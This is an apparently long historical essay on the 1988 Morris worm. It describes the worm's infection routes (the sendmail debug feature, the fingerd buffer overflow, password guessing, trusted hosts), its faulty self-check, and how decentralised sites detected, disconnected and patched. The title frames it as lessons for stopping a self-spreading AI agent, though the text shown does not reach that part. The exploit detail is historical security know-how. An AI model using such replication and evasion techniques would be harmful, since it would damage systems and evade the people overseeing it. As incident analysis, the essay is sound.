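# How the 1988 Morris worm was stopped with no one in charge, and what that shows about stopping a new kind of AI agent

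## The Internet of 1988, the worm, and who had power to stop it

The Morris worm was a self-copying program that began spreading through the Internet on the evening of Wednesday 2 November 1988 and overloaded computers at most major research centres in the United States. The Internet had no plan for such an emergency and no body with authority over the whole network. Administrators and programmers, most of them at universities, cleared the worm from most sites by the evening of Friday 4 November.

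### A network that nobody ran

The fullest official description of the Internet at that time is *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. GAO counted over 60,000 hosts (computers attached to the network, each run by its own site) on more than 500 networks. The Internet had just over 50 networks in late 1983, and a 1982 network database listed only about 200 hosts. By October 1988 the National Science Foundation (NSF) estimated that more than half a million people used the Internet, mainly for email among researchers.

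The oldest part of the Internet was ARPANET, which the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, had set up as an experiment in 1969. In 1983 the department moved its operational military traffic to a second network, MILNET, under the Defense Communications Agency. Both networks were part of the Internet and carried only unclassified material. They were connected by gateways called mailbridges, which passed traffic between them. The NSF then paid for a long-distance network linking its six supercomputing centres, and by September 1988 about 290 campus networks had connected to it through some 13 regional networks. The Department of Energy, NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services also ran their own research networks.

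None of these bodies was in charge of the others. The early planners had left each computer's security to the site that owned it, because they thought the owner could best judge how much protection it needed. A DARPA official told GAO that this decentralisation had given the Internet the flexibility to grow. Each network also had its own operations centre, which monitored only that network. Five federal agencies had formed a coordinating committee in the autumn of 1987, but it was informal, and the aims GAO lists for it are joint research, shared resources, lower costs and common planning of international links, not security. Later in November 1988, Gellman (1988) told Washington Post readers in *The Computer Heard ‘Round the Nation* that committees set technical standards but no one really "runs" the network. One computer manager told him that it relied mostly on peer pressure.

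Each site depended on its systems managers, who decided which software a machine ran, fixed its faults and set the rules for passwords. Many of them were researchers who did the job part-time, and their skill varied a great deal. Some had many machines to look after, and the University of California, Berkeley, had over 2,000 hosts. Users told GAO that managers at research sites often cared little about security, since every precaution made the machines somewhat less convenient to use.

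### How the worm got in

*The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) defines a worm as a program that can run by itself and can copy a fully working version of itself to other machines. A virus is code that adds itself to another program and runs only when that program runs. Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University who helped fight the 1988 program, insisted on calling it a worm. GAO called it a virus in deference to popular use. Eichin and Rochlis, two members of the MIT team that took the program apart, also called it a virus in *With Microscope and Tweezers* (1989), arguing from a comparison with biology. Spafford's word fits better because the program modified no other program.

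Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wrote the worm to demonstrate how weak network security was. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The Second Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991).

The worm could run only on Sun 3 and VAX computers that used a version of the UNIX operating system derived from Berkeley's. That still left many possible targets, because a Berkeley researcher estimated that about three-quarters of the computers on the Internet ran some version of UNIX. The worm could spread between machines in four ways.

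One was sendmail, the program that delivered mail on most Berkeley UNIX machines. It had a debugging feature for testing mail systems, which anyone could switch on remotely. The sender could then address a message to a set of commands instead of a person, and the receiving machine would run the commands. The worm sent messages of this kind. The feature should not have been available on working machines. Eichin and Rochlis report that several people had warned Berkeley about it during an earlier release, but that Berkeley's next version and Sun's own releases still came with it enabled. A site that had sendmail's source code, the text its programmers write, could rebuild the program without the feature, but many sites had only the finished program supplied by the manufacturer.

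Another was fingerd, a small program that answered queries from the network about a machine's users, such as a person's full name or telephone extension. Fingerd set aside 512 bytes of memory for each query but never checked whether the query fitted. The worm sent 536 bytes. The extra bytes overwrote the record of where the computer should resume when fingerd had finished, redirecting it to instructions inside the query that gave the worm a command line on the machine. Morris had written this attack only for the VAX; on a Sun, the same query just crashed fingerd. Students at the University of California, Santa Cruz had apparently already broken in through a similar fault in a different finger server in May 1988, according to Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm*, an analysis from the University of Utah. The administrator there noticed that Berkeley's server had a similar flaw and wrote to Berkeley,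 where nobody grasped how serious it was.

The worm also guessed passwords. UNIX kept all users' encrypted passwords in a file that anyone on the machine could read, so a program could encrypt a guess, compare the result with the file and repeat this thousands of times without leaving a trace in the security logs. The worm tried the obvious choices first: no password at all, the user's account name, the account name twice over or backwards, and the user's first or last name. It then tried a list of 432 words that it carried, followed by the machine's own online dictionary. Some sites reported that this broke more than half of their passwords. When the worm found a password, it tried it on the same user's accounts on other machines, because people often reused their passwords.

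The remaining route needed no password. A site or a single user could list other machines as "trusted", which allowed a person logged in to one of them to use the local machine without further proof of identity. Colleagues who shared several computers relied on this feature daily. The trust was usually mutual, so the worm could use the lists on an infected machine to find others it could enter. Once it reached one computer in a department, it spread quickly to the rest this way.

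Some of these routes were easier to close than others. The openings in sendmail and fingerd were programming faults that a programmer with the source code could fix in an evening. Using weak passwords and trusting other machines were habits, which Seeley thought were far harder to change, because users dislike typing passwords between machines they use all day, and people who have to remember many passwords are likely to write them down. The worm tried one route after another on each target until something worked, so it could still infect a machine with a repaired sendmail through fingerd or through a neighbour that the machine trusted.

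### Two stages

Whichever route the worm took, once it could run commands on a new machine, the infection always followed the same steps. The worm sent over a 99-line program as source code, used the victim's own compiler to turn it into a program the machine could execute, and started it. This first stage then connected back to the attacking machine and fetched the main program in two versions, one for the Sun and one for the VAX, along with a copy of the 99 lines to use against the next victim.

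The main program arrived almost ready to run, but a second standard tool, the linker, still had to join it to the local machine's software libraries. The worm did this in a temporary directory open to every user, and normally named the finished program "sh", after the ordinary UNIX command interpreter. An administrator who listed the running programs would see only innocent-looking entries. The worm then read its files into memory and deleted them from the disk.

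Because of its design, the worm needed a working compiler and linker under their usual names on the target computer, and the ability to create its file in the temporary directory. A site could block an infection by removing any one of these, without knowing which of the four routes the worm had used. Restarting a computer also removed the worm, because it was in memory. But administrators who tried this found that the relief lasted only minutes, since infected machines nearby kept attacking and the restarted computer was still vulnerable.

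Each copy of the worm built its own list of targets from the machine it was on, with no central list to draw from. It first attacked gateways, the computers that joined networks together, which it found in the machine's records of network routes. It then tried hosts named in local files, and finally random addresses it generated.

### Why machines seized up

Morris meant the worm to be hard to notice. According to the Second Circuit, he wanted it to use little computing time, and he knew that several copies on one computer would slow the machine and reveal the worm. He therefore designed a new copy to try to contact any copy already on the machine. If one answered, one of the two, picked at random, was supposed to quit.

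The worm's check for existing copies had an exception that did much of the harm. Morris worried that administrators would defeat the worm by making their computers falsely report that a copy was already there, so he had the worm ignore the answer one time in seven. The court describes this as copying after every seventh "yes", while Spafford and Seeley, who worked from the program itself, describe a random one-in-seven chance that a new copy never made the check. Spafford called such copies "immortal". One site at Utah recorded nearly 150 attacks through sendmail alone on the Thursday. If every one of those had delivered a copy to a single machine, about 21 would have been immortal.

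The check was faulty even when it ran. A copy that lost the draw kept running until it had listed its targets and tried a first batch of passwords on every account, and it had usually attacked at least one other machine before the draw. Copies that started within a few seconds of one another often failed to make contact. On a busy computer the exchange took too long, and a copy that received no answer in time carried on and took no part in later checks, so the check worked worst on the machines that most needed it. New copies also inherited no record of where their parent had been, and they promptly attacked the machine they had come from. Seeley concluded that within an hour or two of the first infection, a computer might be running nothing but worms.

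Eichin and Rochlis regarded the faulty check as critical to the worm's failure, because the load it created made people look for a cause. The response in 1988 was therefore quick partly because of Morris's mistakes. Computer experts told GAO that a slightly improved version could have erased files, or could have gone unnoticed for weeks while it altered information.

Morris had no way to recall the worm. Apart from the transfers by which it spread, a copy exchanged messages only with other copies on the same computer. Its one routine for contacting the outside was meant to send a single byte to a machine at Berkeley from about one copy in fifteen. A programming error prevented any byte from being sent, and Berkeley's administrators never found a program waiting to receive one. Morris soon saw that the worm was multiplying much faster than he had expected. All he could do was turn to a friend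 at Harvard, and an anonymous message with instructions for stopping the worm went out from there.

### How many machines, at what cost

The usual estimate that the worm infected 6,000 computers comes from a television interview. On the evening of Thursday 3 November, a Boston camera crew visited MIT, where two senior computing staff mentioned that the Internet had 60,000 hosts and that perhaps 10% of MIT's 2,000 were infected. Eichin and Rochlis, who were there, call the percentage "a pure guess", though one that seemed reasonable that night. Reporters applied the 10% to all 60,000 hosts. Some explained the calculation, while others reported only that at least 6,000 machines had been hit.

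GAO pointed out that the method was weak because other sites did not have the same share of vulnerable machines as MIT. A Harvard researcher who had questioned users over the Internet put the number between 1,000 and 3,000, or roughly 2% to 5% of all hosts. That estimate at least rests on reports from the sites, but its lower end is hard to reconcile with a message from Stanford, quoted by Eichin and Rochlis, which said the worm had reached most of the about 2,500 UNIX machines on that campus. If the message was right, the worm reached more than 1,250 machines at Stanford alone. No official count exists, and GAO gave as one reason that no organisation was responsible for making one.

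The damage was lost time. Computers were unusable for hours or days, and skilled staff spent that time cleaning them. The worm did not destroy or alter files, pass on private mail or disclose passwords. It did not reach classified systems, which were not connected to the Internet.

Estimates of the financial losses are even less precise. The Harvard researcher put the total between $100,000 and $10 million, a range too wide to be of much use. The lower figure is certainly too low, because Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated its own loss at $100,000 and NASA's Ames Research Center at $72,500, mostly in staff time. The Second Circuit put the cost of dealing with the worm at each installation at anywhere from $200 to more than $53,000, though both laboratories' own estimates are well above $53,000.

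### Who could have stopped it

A chokepoint is a place or party that a program's activity must pass through, so acting there stops the program in many places at once. Control over the Internet of 1988 was divided as follows.

| Party | What it controlled | What it could do about the worm |
|---|---|---|
| Sites: universities, laboratories, agencies | Their own hosts, with the software, settings and passwords on them | Stop it entirely, but only on their own machines |
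| Operators of the 500 or so networks | The traffic of their own network | Cut that network off, legitimate traffic included |
| Defense Communications Agency | MILNET and the mailbridges to ARPANET | Separate the two networks |
| Computer Systems Research Group at Berkeley | The version of UNIX that the worm attacked | Write and publish one repair for many machines |
| Vendors such as Sun and Digital Equipment | Their own versions of that UNIX | Supply repairs to customers who could not make them |

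DARPA and the NSF are not in the table because their power was mainly over funding. They could decide which networks to build, but other people owned the computers on those networks, and neither agency could order a university to switch one off.

In transit, the worm looked like ordinary mail and queries, and it could be detected only after it had infected a computer. Network operators therefore could not block it without blocking all traffic, including messages explaining how to remove it. The mailbridges between ARPANET and MILNET were the closest thing to a chokepoint in the physical network, and the Defense Communications Agency closed them on the Thursday. This could keep the worm from crossing between the two networks, but both had infected machines, which could still infect others on the same side.

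The software was a better candidate for a chokepoint. Every machine the worm could infect ran programs descended from Berkeley's, so a few people who knew that code could write a repair for thousands of computers. Berkeley's Computer Systems Research Group was also unusually well placed to distribute it. The group generally gave its users the source code, which most vendors kept to themselves, and it routinely sent out corrections over the network. It published its first patch, a change to a program that closes a flaw, on Thursday morning. But it had no way to install anything on other people's machines, so it was a chokepoint only for writing the repair.

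Customers without source code had to rely on vendors for fixes, and vendors had trouble supplying them. Officials of one large company told GAO that it sold three or four computer designs, each with several versions of UNIX, so a single correction required about 12 patches. The company had to test each patch in case it opened a new security hole. It also had trouble keeping track of customers without maintenance contracts, and where a contractor had resold the machines, it might not know who the customers were.

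That left the people who ran the individual machines. Any of them could end the infection on a computer within minutes by unplugging it from the network, and could keep the worm out for good by closing the routes it used, if someone told them how. But they could be hard to reach. GAO found that some sites did not know who their own systems managers were.

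## Wednesday night to Thursday noon: machines and networks are cut off

At most sites, the first sign of the worm was a slow computer. Administrators judged how busy a UNIX machine was by its load average, roughly the number of programs waiting for a turn on the processor. Outside working hours, a gateway's load normally stayed below 10. In Spafford's chronology, the load on a gateway at the University of Utah rose to 100 within about an hour of infection, and Princeton's main computer reached 68 and crashed. At 6:46 on Thursday morning (all times here are Eastern), Clifford Stoll, who was fighting the worm at the Center for Astrophysics at Harvard, sent the email *Virus on the Arpanet* (1988). He wrote that hundreds or thousands of jobs would start on a machine and it would stop responding.

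Slow computers were common, though, and people assumed familiar causes. Pascal Chesnais, a researcher working late at MIT's Media Laboratory, noticed the trouble after 10 pm on Wednesday and, as Eichin and Rochlis report, took it for "a local runaway program", an ordinary program that had malfunctioned. He and his colleagues killed the stray processes and the machines recovered, which seemed to confirm their mistaken diagnosis, so the group went out for ice cream. Chesnais told the Wall Street Journal, in *Spreading a Virus* (1988), that when they came back around midnight the system was as slow as if 20 or 30 people were using it. By 2:30 am they were sure that something was arriving through the mail.

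Spafford made a similar mistake at Purdue. At 7:30 on Thursday morning his machines were too overloaded for him to read his mail, which included a warning from Berkeley. One machine had a recurring hardware fault, so he blamed that and asked for a restart. He read the warning 48 minutes later. At Project Athena, MIT's campus computing project, Richard Basch saw a single odd error message at about 4 am and ignored it because he had coursework to finish.

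A few sites had better evidence of the worm than slow machines. At 10:15 pm, software that monitored incoming mail at Berkeley raised an alarm about unusual commands. Berkeley contained the worm faster than other sites because of this early warning, according to the Wall Street Journal. The *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) reports that SRI International, a research institute in California, detected the worm through odd command usage and an excess of entries in its audit records. The National Computer Security Center, a branch of the National Security Agency, held that meeting on 8 November to review the attack.

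The Media Lab's logs contained a clue of this kind, but nobody was checking them. The worm tested many targets by opening a remote-login connection and dropping it at once, which left an error message on the target. Eichin and Rochlis later found many of these messages from 9:48 pm on Wednesday, before Chesnais noticed anything. But the same message had appeared every few days since late October, probably by accident, and it did not include the address of the connecting machine.

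The response also depended on whether anyone was awake. The worm attacked Princeton at 10:34 pm, according to the university's records, but nobody there noticed until midnight, when Victor Dukhovni, a 25-year-old programmer about to go to bed, connected from home to make a backup. He was new to the job and had no home telephone numbers for colleagues who could help, so he worked alone until 7:30 am and then shut down the mathematics department's system. At New York University nobody noticed until 9:30 am, and by then the worm was on all 15 workstations at the mathematics institute.

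### Why cleaning a machine did not help

Killing the worm's processes was easy for an expert who could recognise them. In a DARPA memo of 8 November, kept with the National Computer Security Center's proceedings, William Scherlis and Stephen Squires called this "fast relief but not immunization". Peter Yee, at Berkeley, had warned other sites during the night that removing the files the worm left behind was "not enough, as they will come back".

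Two logs in Spafford's chronology indicate how soon the worm would try a connected machine again. A machine in the University of Chicago's physics department recorded over 225 attempts to enter through fingerd between midnight and 7:30 am on Thursday, or about one every two minutes, all from computers at Cornell. The University of Pennsylvania logged 210 attempts in the 12 hours after 10:59 pm on Wednesday, or about one every 3.4 minutes. Once a fix existed, disinfecting a computer took 20 minutes, according to the Wall Street Journal. An administrator who left a machine connected during those 20 minutes would have faced about ten more attempts at Chicago's rate, or about six at Pennsylvania's.

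These figures count attempts, many of which could not have succeeded. No machine at Pennsylvania was susceptible, so all 210 attempts there failed. The Wall Street Journal reported that the security system on a University of Maryland computer logged about 2,000 failures. Morris had written the fingerd attack only for the VAX, so it could not work on any other machine.

The logs may also overstate how often a single copy of the worm would return to a vulnerable machine. A copy that got into a host marked it as infected and left it alone for up to 12 hours, whereas a host that resisted could attract repeated attempts. But the Chicago count covers only one of the worm's routes and attacks from only one university, and new copies started without these marks. Even if only one attempt in ten had succeeded, a cleaned machine that was still vulnerable and connected would have been reinfected after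 20 minutes on average at Chicago's rate of attack.

Attacks could also come from inside a site's own network. MIT's Statistics Center caught the worm through a guest account with a weak password and the account of a former staff member, both on one Sun workstation. From there it spread to every host in the center. The staff tried for some time to remove it, but each machine they cleaned caught it again from its neighbours, and at about 11 am on Thursday they telephoned Project Athena for help. The staff had to separate the machines from one another or stop them all at once, because the machines would have kept reinfecting each other even if the center's outside link had been cut.

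The same thing happened on a larger scale at the University of California, San Diego, where the manager of the academic network tracked the worm through 20 to 40 computers. *Containing Computer Virus*, in the Los Angeles Times, describes the worm moving back and forth between them and making new copies at every step. A friend at Berkeley told the user of one San Diego machine that it was infecting Berkeley's computers and asked him to shut it down. A friend at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh then called with the same news. A site that disconnected an infected machine therefore protected others as well as itself. Only somebody at Cornell could stop the attempts on Chicago's machines at their source, and people at Chicago could telephone to ask for that but could not order it.

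### Who disconnected and who stayed

Each site decided for itself, usually in the small hours and with little idea of what the worm might do. NASA's Ames Research Center cut all its outside communications at midnight. The table below compares the decisions for which participants recorded times.

| Site | What it cut | From | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Media Lab | Its building's link to the rest of the campus | Thursday 11:30 am, after a shorter break overnight | Friday 2:30 pm |
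| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Its outside links and its internal networks | Thursday 4:48 am | Internal networks Thursday 3 pm, outside links Friday noon |
| Army Ballistic Research Laboratory | Its links to MILNET | Thursday 10 am | Planned for noon on Tuesday 8 November |
| MIT mathematics department | Its link to the rest of the campus | Thursday 10:15 am | Thursday 3:15 pm |
| MIT as a whole | Never its outside links | – | – |
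| Berkeley | Sendmail, fingerd and other services on its own machines, never its outside links | About midnight on Wednesday | – |

In a paper he brought to the post-mortem meeting, Eichin explained that the Media Lab cut itself off because the worm was taking computing power from work in progress, while losing the network was a minor problem. Chesnais told the Wall Street Journal that the worm attacked the lab again at 5 pm on Thursday. If the lab was already isolated by then, the attack came from inside. However, an early draft of the MIT chronology puts the Thursday cut at 11:30 pm instead of 11:30 am, in which case the attack could have come from outside.

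According to the chronology in the National Computer Security Center's proceedings, Livermore restarted its internal networks at noon Pacific time (3 pm Eastern) on Thursday and went back on the outside network at noon Eastern on Friday. The narrative in the same document says that staff had installed the fixes on all computers "by noon Thursday" and that the machines then came back on line, which reads as if the laboratory had rejoined the Internet within hours. The laboratory's own later account matches the chronology, saying that it restored the internal network in less than a day and reconnected to the Internet on Friday. Livermore was therefore off the Internet for about 31 hours, although the worm infected only six of its computers.

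Livermore also tested whether it was safe to reconnect. At about 6:30 am, less than two hours after disconnecting, staff installed the first sendmail repair on one VAX and reconnected it. The worm got back in. They lost the use of one machine for a while, but the test kept them from reconnecting the whole laboratory with a repair that left other routes open.

The Ballistic Research Laboratory, an Army weapons laboratory in Maryland, was slower to disconnect and much slower to reconnect. It had heard of the worm by 9 pm on Wednesday, and the worm entered one of its machines at 11:45 pm. At 3 am on Thursday that machine was attacking others, but the laboratory did not disconnect until 10 am. By noon it had checked its internal network and found nothing. Army rules required the laboratory's hosts to defend their own connections, and the worm had attacked only one or two of them. The laboratory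 still planned to stay off for just over five days, because it was designing weapons and wanted to be sure that every machine was clean and protected.

This caution had some basis, because the worm was still active after most sites were clean. Late on Thursday the laboratory connected one specially protected machine to MILNET as a trap, and it caught the worm just after midnight on Saturday. But the machine had been connected for 25 and a half hours by then, so attacks had become much rarer than they were at Chicago on Thursday morning.

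At SRI's Science and Technology center, staff shut down more than 120 machines at noon on Thursday. They then found the worm on a third to a half of them, so at least 60 were clean. SRI's Computer Science Laboratory was largely unaffected and closed its gateway for only about two hours. Boston University also cut its external links, and at 10 am the Department of Energy advised its seven ARPANET hosts to leave the network. Livermore, one of the department's own laboratories, had left on its own more than five hours earlier.

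The group that ran MIT's campus network never severed the university's outside connections, and "loathed the thought" of doing so, Eichin and Rochlis write. Staying connected was perhaps less risky for MIT than for others, since its network gateways ran the university's own software instead of UNIX and were immune to the worm. Individual departments did cut connections. At the Laboratory for Computer Science, two graduate students switched off network equipment at about 8 am, which also cut off people whose computers did not run UNIX and could not catch the worm. When those people complained, the students restored the network at about 11:15 am and unplugged only the UNIX machines. This isolated the vulnerable computers, but somebody had to know which ones they were and go round to unplug them.

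Berkeley also kept its outside connection. The Wall Street Journal reported that Berkeley shut off communications to most of its computers and set a trap to capture the worm for study.

### The mailbridges

At 11:30 am on Thursday the Defense Communications Agency closed the mailbridges, the closest thing the network had to a chokepoint. It "looped back" the ports on both sides, so traffic arriving at a bridge returned to the network it came from.

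The closure came too late to keep the worm out of MILNET. The Ballistic Research Laboratory had had an infected machine on the network since 11:45 the night before, almost 12 hours earlier. Stoll says he alerted the operations centres of both networks at 5 am, and the University of Pittsburgh alerted the MILNET monitoring centre at 5:15, more than six hours before the agency acted. In his email at 6:46, Stoll wrote that the worm was spreading very quickly over MILNET. But to keep the worm out, the agency would have had to close the bridges before 11:45 pm on Wednesday, less than three hours after the first sites noticed anything and while Chesnais's group still thought it had a local fault.

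The monitoring centre did not discover the worm on its own because nothing looked unusual in the constant reports it received on the state of the network. The reports could reveal that a host had stopped responding, but it was normal for one or several hosts to go down. The worm's messages passed for ordinary traffic, so its spread looked like "routine host activity", as the agency told the post-mortem meeting. No one telephoned to suggest otherwise until early Thursday.

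Anyone looking at which machines contacted which could have recognised the worm's traffic. At 4:51 am Chris Hanson of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory reported that computers in a neighbouring laboratory were trying to log in to several gateways every one or two seconds, and had been doing so for hours. Thousands of these connections from an ordinary computer at night were hard to explain, even though a single one would have been unremarkable. The monitoring centre was not collecting the information it needed to see this pattern.

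The participants also disagree about when the bridges reopened. The Ballistic Research Laboratory's slides give 6:45 am on Friday, and the agency's representative said 11 am. Both may be right, since according to the agency's account, MILNET opened early on Friday at the laboratory's request and the rest of the machines returned later that day. The closure therefore lasted between 19 and 24 hours.

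It is hard to credit the closure with much. It kept infected machines on one network from attacking machines on the other, and it must have saved some hosts from reinfection while their managers worked on them, but nobody counted how many. It also blocked ordinary mail between the two networks.

At a Pentagon press conference on Friday afternoon, the director of DARPA described the gateways that linked the Defense Department's separate systems as "control points" (Department of Defense, *News Briefing by Dr Raymond S Colladay*, 1988). The department could indeed close them, but it learned of the worm only after the worm had passed through them.

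### What disconnection gained and what it cost

Disconnecting a single site stopped every attack from outside, which the mailbridges could not do, and let staff repair machines without the worm attacking again while they worked. On Thursday morning nobody could be sure that the worm was not altering or erasing files, so a manager who stayed connected until that was known risked losing much more than a day's network service. Colladay told reporters that disconnecting was the first thing DARPA did. He said it was off the network for about 24 hours, but according to the memo by Scherlis and Squires, its machines were back within 18 hours of the worm's arrival.

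The obvious drawback of disconnecting was lost work. Disconnecting Ames cut off 52,000 users, according to the Wall Street Journal. The Los Angeles Times (1988) instead reports that some 52,000 computers in NASA's research community had to be taken off the network for checking. The Journal's version is far more plausible, since 52,000 computers would have been most of the roughly 60,000 hosts on the Internet. A NASA spokesman told the Journal that each of these outside researchers had spent four to eight hours checking for the worm, a total of 142 years of work. That total is about right if all 52,000 did so, which is hard to believe because many of them must have shared machines.

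A site that disconnected also lost its main source of help, because researchers communicated mostly by email and the repairs travelled over the same network as the worm. Chesnais wrote in a notice posted at 3:10 am on Thursday that the Media Lab would refuse all outside mail until someone found a way of killing the worm and "telling everyone how to do it without using email". Stoll's colleagues at Harvard complained that they could not reach sites that had disconnected. GAO judged that disconnection was "effective in the short run" but impeded communication about fixes, and Spafford found that it hampered the spread of Berkeley's first instructions.

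This mattered less to sites that could get news by telephone. Livermore stayed in close contact with Berkeley all night and learned by phone that a fix for sendmail was coming, so it lost little by leaving the network. Dukhovni didn't have even his colleagues' phone numbers, and he would have been in a bad position if Princeton had cut itself off completely. He received Berkeley's solution at about 9 am.

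Many sites disconnected most of their computers but left one or two running to exchange messages with other sites and to study the worm. According to Scherlis and Squires, most of the systems programmers who stayed online did so by killing copies of the worm as fast as they appeared. This kept a machine usable for mail, but a skilled person had to stay at the keyboard for as long as the attacks continued, and few sites could have spared someone for every computer they owned.

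Managers could disconnect their machines on suspicion alone, but before reconnecting them they had to believe that the machines were clean and that the repairs worked. Most machines were back on the Internet by Tuesday 8 November. Spafford reports that some sites were still off more than three weeks after the attack because they doubted the security of their own systems.

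## Thursday: warnings travel over the network under attack

Stanford noticed the worm at 9 pm on Wednesday, but nobody wrote to the Internet at large about it until 2:28 on Thursday morning. For the rest of that day, the people fighting the worm warned one another mostly over the network it was overloading. The table shows the main messages, with all times in Eastern.

| Message | Sent | Channel | Arrived | Effect |
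|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Yee's alert | Thursday 2:28 am | TCP-IP mailing list | Thursday morning for some readers, Thursday evening for others | First general warning, with a telephone number at Berkeley |
| Andy Sudduth's anonymous warning | 3:34 am | The same list, through a machine at Brown University | Saturday 5:59 am at MIT | Almost none |
| Keith Bostic's first fix | Just before 6 am | TCP-IP list, Usenet and direct mail | 6:38 am at one site; read at Purdue at 8:18 am | First repair for sendmail |
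| Clifford Stoll's warning | 6:46 am | RISKS Digest, an edited newsletter | 6:52 pm | Little, after a 12-hour wait |
| Edward Wang's explanation of the fingerd attack | 8:07 am | Mail within Berkeley | Unread for over 12 hours | None; others had to work it out again |
| Gene Spafford's copy of Bostic's fix | 8:18 am | Mail to over 30 administrators, a mailing list and Usenet | By 10:07 am at MIT, 9 pm at Maryland | First notice of the worm for most of the 30 |
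| Purdue's explanation of the fingerd attack | About 6 pm | Mail | Never left Purdue | None |
| The phage list | 9:20 pm | Mailing list at Purdue | Almost at once | Kept the people working on the worm in touch |

### Two warnings before dawn

Yee was a Berkeley student who worked under contract for NASA, according to eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* (2001). He wrote to TCP-IP, a discussion list about the Internet's protocols sent from a machine at SRI. His message, *Internet VIRUS alert* (1988), named five sites under attack, described how the worm arrived by mail, and advised readers to turn off five services. One of those services was mail, so a site that followed his advice could no longer receive messages about a fix. But he gave a Berkeley telephone number where he and his colleagues Phil Lapsley and Kurt Pires could answer questions.

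The records disagree about when Yee sent the alert. The archived copy, Eichin and Rochlis, and Seeley all give 2:28 am, while Spafford gives 2:38. The National Computer Security Center's chronology gives 11:28 pm on Wednesday, probably a Pacific time mistaken for Eastern. That time cannot be right, because Yee listed Livermore among the victims and the same chronology dates the attack on Livermore to 1:05 am on Thursday.

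The alert spread unevenly. At 11:37 am, more than nine hours after the alert, a reader named Jerry Scott was still asking whether the program at fault was sendmail, which Yee had not named. LeFebvre (1988) reprinted the alert in a special issue, *Sun-Spots Digest, v7n4*, only that evening, after CNN had reported on the worm, and many users of Sun computers would not have seen it before then.

Andy Sudduth, the friend at Harvard whom Morris had telephoned, sent the second warning at 3:34 am. He gave three instructions: stop running fingerd or repair it, rebuild sendmail without its debugging feature, and stop running the service that let users execute commands remotely with a password. All three were correct, and nobody else had yet publicly explained the fingerd attack. Sudduth hid his identity by connecting from Harvard to the mail port of a machine at Brown University and typing the message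 in by hand under an invented address.

Each machine that receives an email adds the time of receipt to the message's header. Eichin and Rochlis print the header of the copy that reached MIT's Project Athena. The journey it records is given below, with the one Pacific time converted.

| Received by | Time (Eastern) | Time since sending |
|---|---|---|
| Machine at Brown University | Thursday 3:34 am | – |
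| CSNET mail relay, which served computer science departments | Thursday 3:47 am | 13 minutes |
| Machine at SRI that distributed the list | Saturday 2:23 am | 46 hours 49 minutes |
| Project Athena, MIT | Saturday 5:59 am | 50 hours 24 minutes |

In their text, however, Eichin and Rochlis write that the message waited 20 hours at the relay and took another 6 to reach MIT. The National Computer Security Center's chronology also gives this 26-hour total, which is almost exactly a day less than the header's 50 hours. The error probably came from reading the header's clock times without converting the Pacific one and mistaking the Friday for a Thursday, which gives about 20 hours and then about 6 and a half. The 50-hour figure also fits better with Seeley, who writes that the relay held the message for almost two days.

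Seeley writes that the relay had been shut down to combat the worm, while Spafford blames overloaded networks and machines. Seeley's explanation is more likely because nearly all of the delay occurred at that one relay. If he is right, shutting down the relay to fight the worm also delayed the instructions for stopping it.

If the warning had arrived promptly, administrators would have known to turn off fingerd almost 16 hours before a detailed public description of the attack on it appeared on Thursday evening. But they would have had to trust a message from "foo", at an address that did not exist. The sender gave no telephone number and ended with "Hope this helps, but more, I hope it is a hoax". A cautious administrator might well have ignored him, although a site would have lost very little by turning off fingerd.

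### Berkeley's fix is passed along

Bostic worked in Berkeley's Computer Systems Research Group and was well known to the people he was writing to. The recorded times for his first fix range from 5:54 to 6:00 am, possibly because computer clocks differed. Bostic (1988), in *Virus fixes*, described three changes that he believed would protect a machine, including one that disabled sendmail's debugging feature. He sent the message to the TCP-IP list and directly to administrators around the country, and posted it to several groups on Usenet, a system of public discussion groups.

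Bostic also sent two of these administrators, Rick Adams and Spafford, a personal note headed "Virus (READ THIS IMMEDIATELY)", asking them to post the fix to whatever newsgroups seemed appropriate. Adams's copy took 40 minutes to arrive, which was slow but still useful. He posted it more than four hours later, at 10:59 am, as a reply to Yee's alert, so most of the delay in this case came after the network had delivered the message.

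Spafford, who had been unable to read his mail on Purdue's overloaded machines, got to the note at 8:18 am. He forwarded the fix to Usenet, to a mailing list for the people who managed Usenet news at Internet sites, and to over 30 other administrators. For most of them, he writes, it was the first they heard of the worm. (Eichin and Rochlis date his message to the mailing list 12 minutes earlier, at 8:06.)

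At MIT, Ted Ts'o of Project Athena saw the copy on the mailing list and forwarded it to the project's programmers at 10:07 am, telling them it was not April Fools' Day. The fix had taken just over four hours to get from Berkeley, by way of Indiana, to the people who ran MIT's campus computing. Ts'o thought Athena's machines were safe, and the servers in regular use were, but the worm was already on several private workstations and development machines.

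The University of Maryland did much worse, receiving Spafford's 8:18 am message at 9 pm, almost 13 hours after he sent it and 22 hours after the worm first attacked its gateways.

Stoll sent his warning to the RISKS Digest, a moderated newsletter about the hazards of computers, so it had to wait for an editor as well as for the network. He suggested that sites on MILNET consider leaving the network, but by the time MIT received the issue at 6:52 pm, the Defense Communications Agency had been blocking traffic between MILNET and ARPANET for seven hours. Stoll dated the message Wednesday, although it was Thursday, and warned readers that he was tired and that they should not believe everything he wrote.

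### Discoveries that stayed where they were made

The worst failures concerned fingerd. Bostic's first fix did not repair it, so a site could follow his instructions for sendmail and still be open to attack through fingerd. Edward Wang, at Berkeley, worked out how the worm attacked fingerd at about 8 am on Thursday and mailed his explanation to Mike Karels, who was in the group writing the fixes. Spafford reports that nobody in the group read it for more than 12 hours. Eichin and Rochlis, who heard the story from Lapsley, write that it went unread until the crisis was over.

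The National Computer Security Center's chronology nevertheless records that Berkeley identified the fingerd problem at 8 am. That is true in a sense, but the people who could turn the discovery into a patch did not know about it. Some of them had been up all night, and they were also busy with visitors for Berkeley's annual Unix workshop, which began at noon Eastern time that day.

Others therefore had to rediscover the same fault. At Purdue, Mike Spitzer and Miek Rowan understood it by about 6 pm, but an error in Purdue's mail system kept their explanation from leaving the university. Eichin and Rochlis instead write that the two men sent their discovery to Spafford and Bostic, and that nobody recognised its importance "in the heat of the moment". Both accounts could be partly true, since Spafford was also at Purdue and could have received a message that never reached Bostic at Berkeley.

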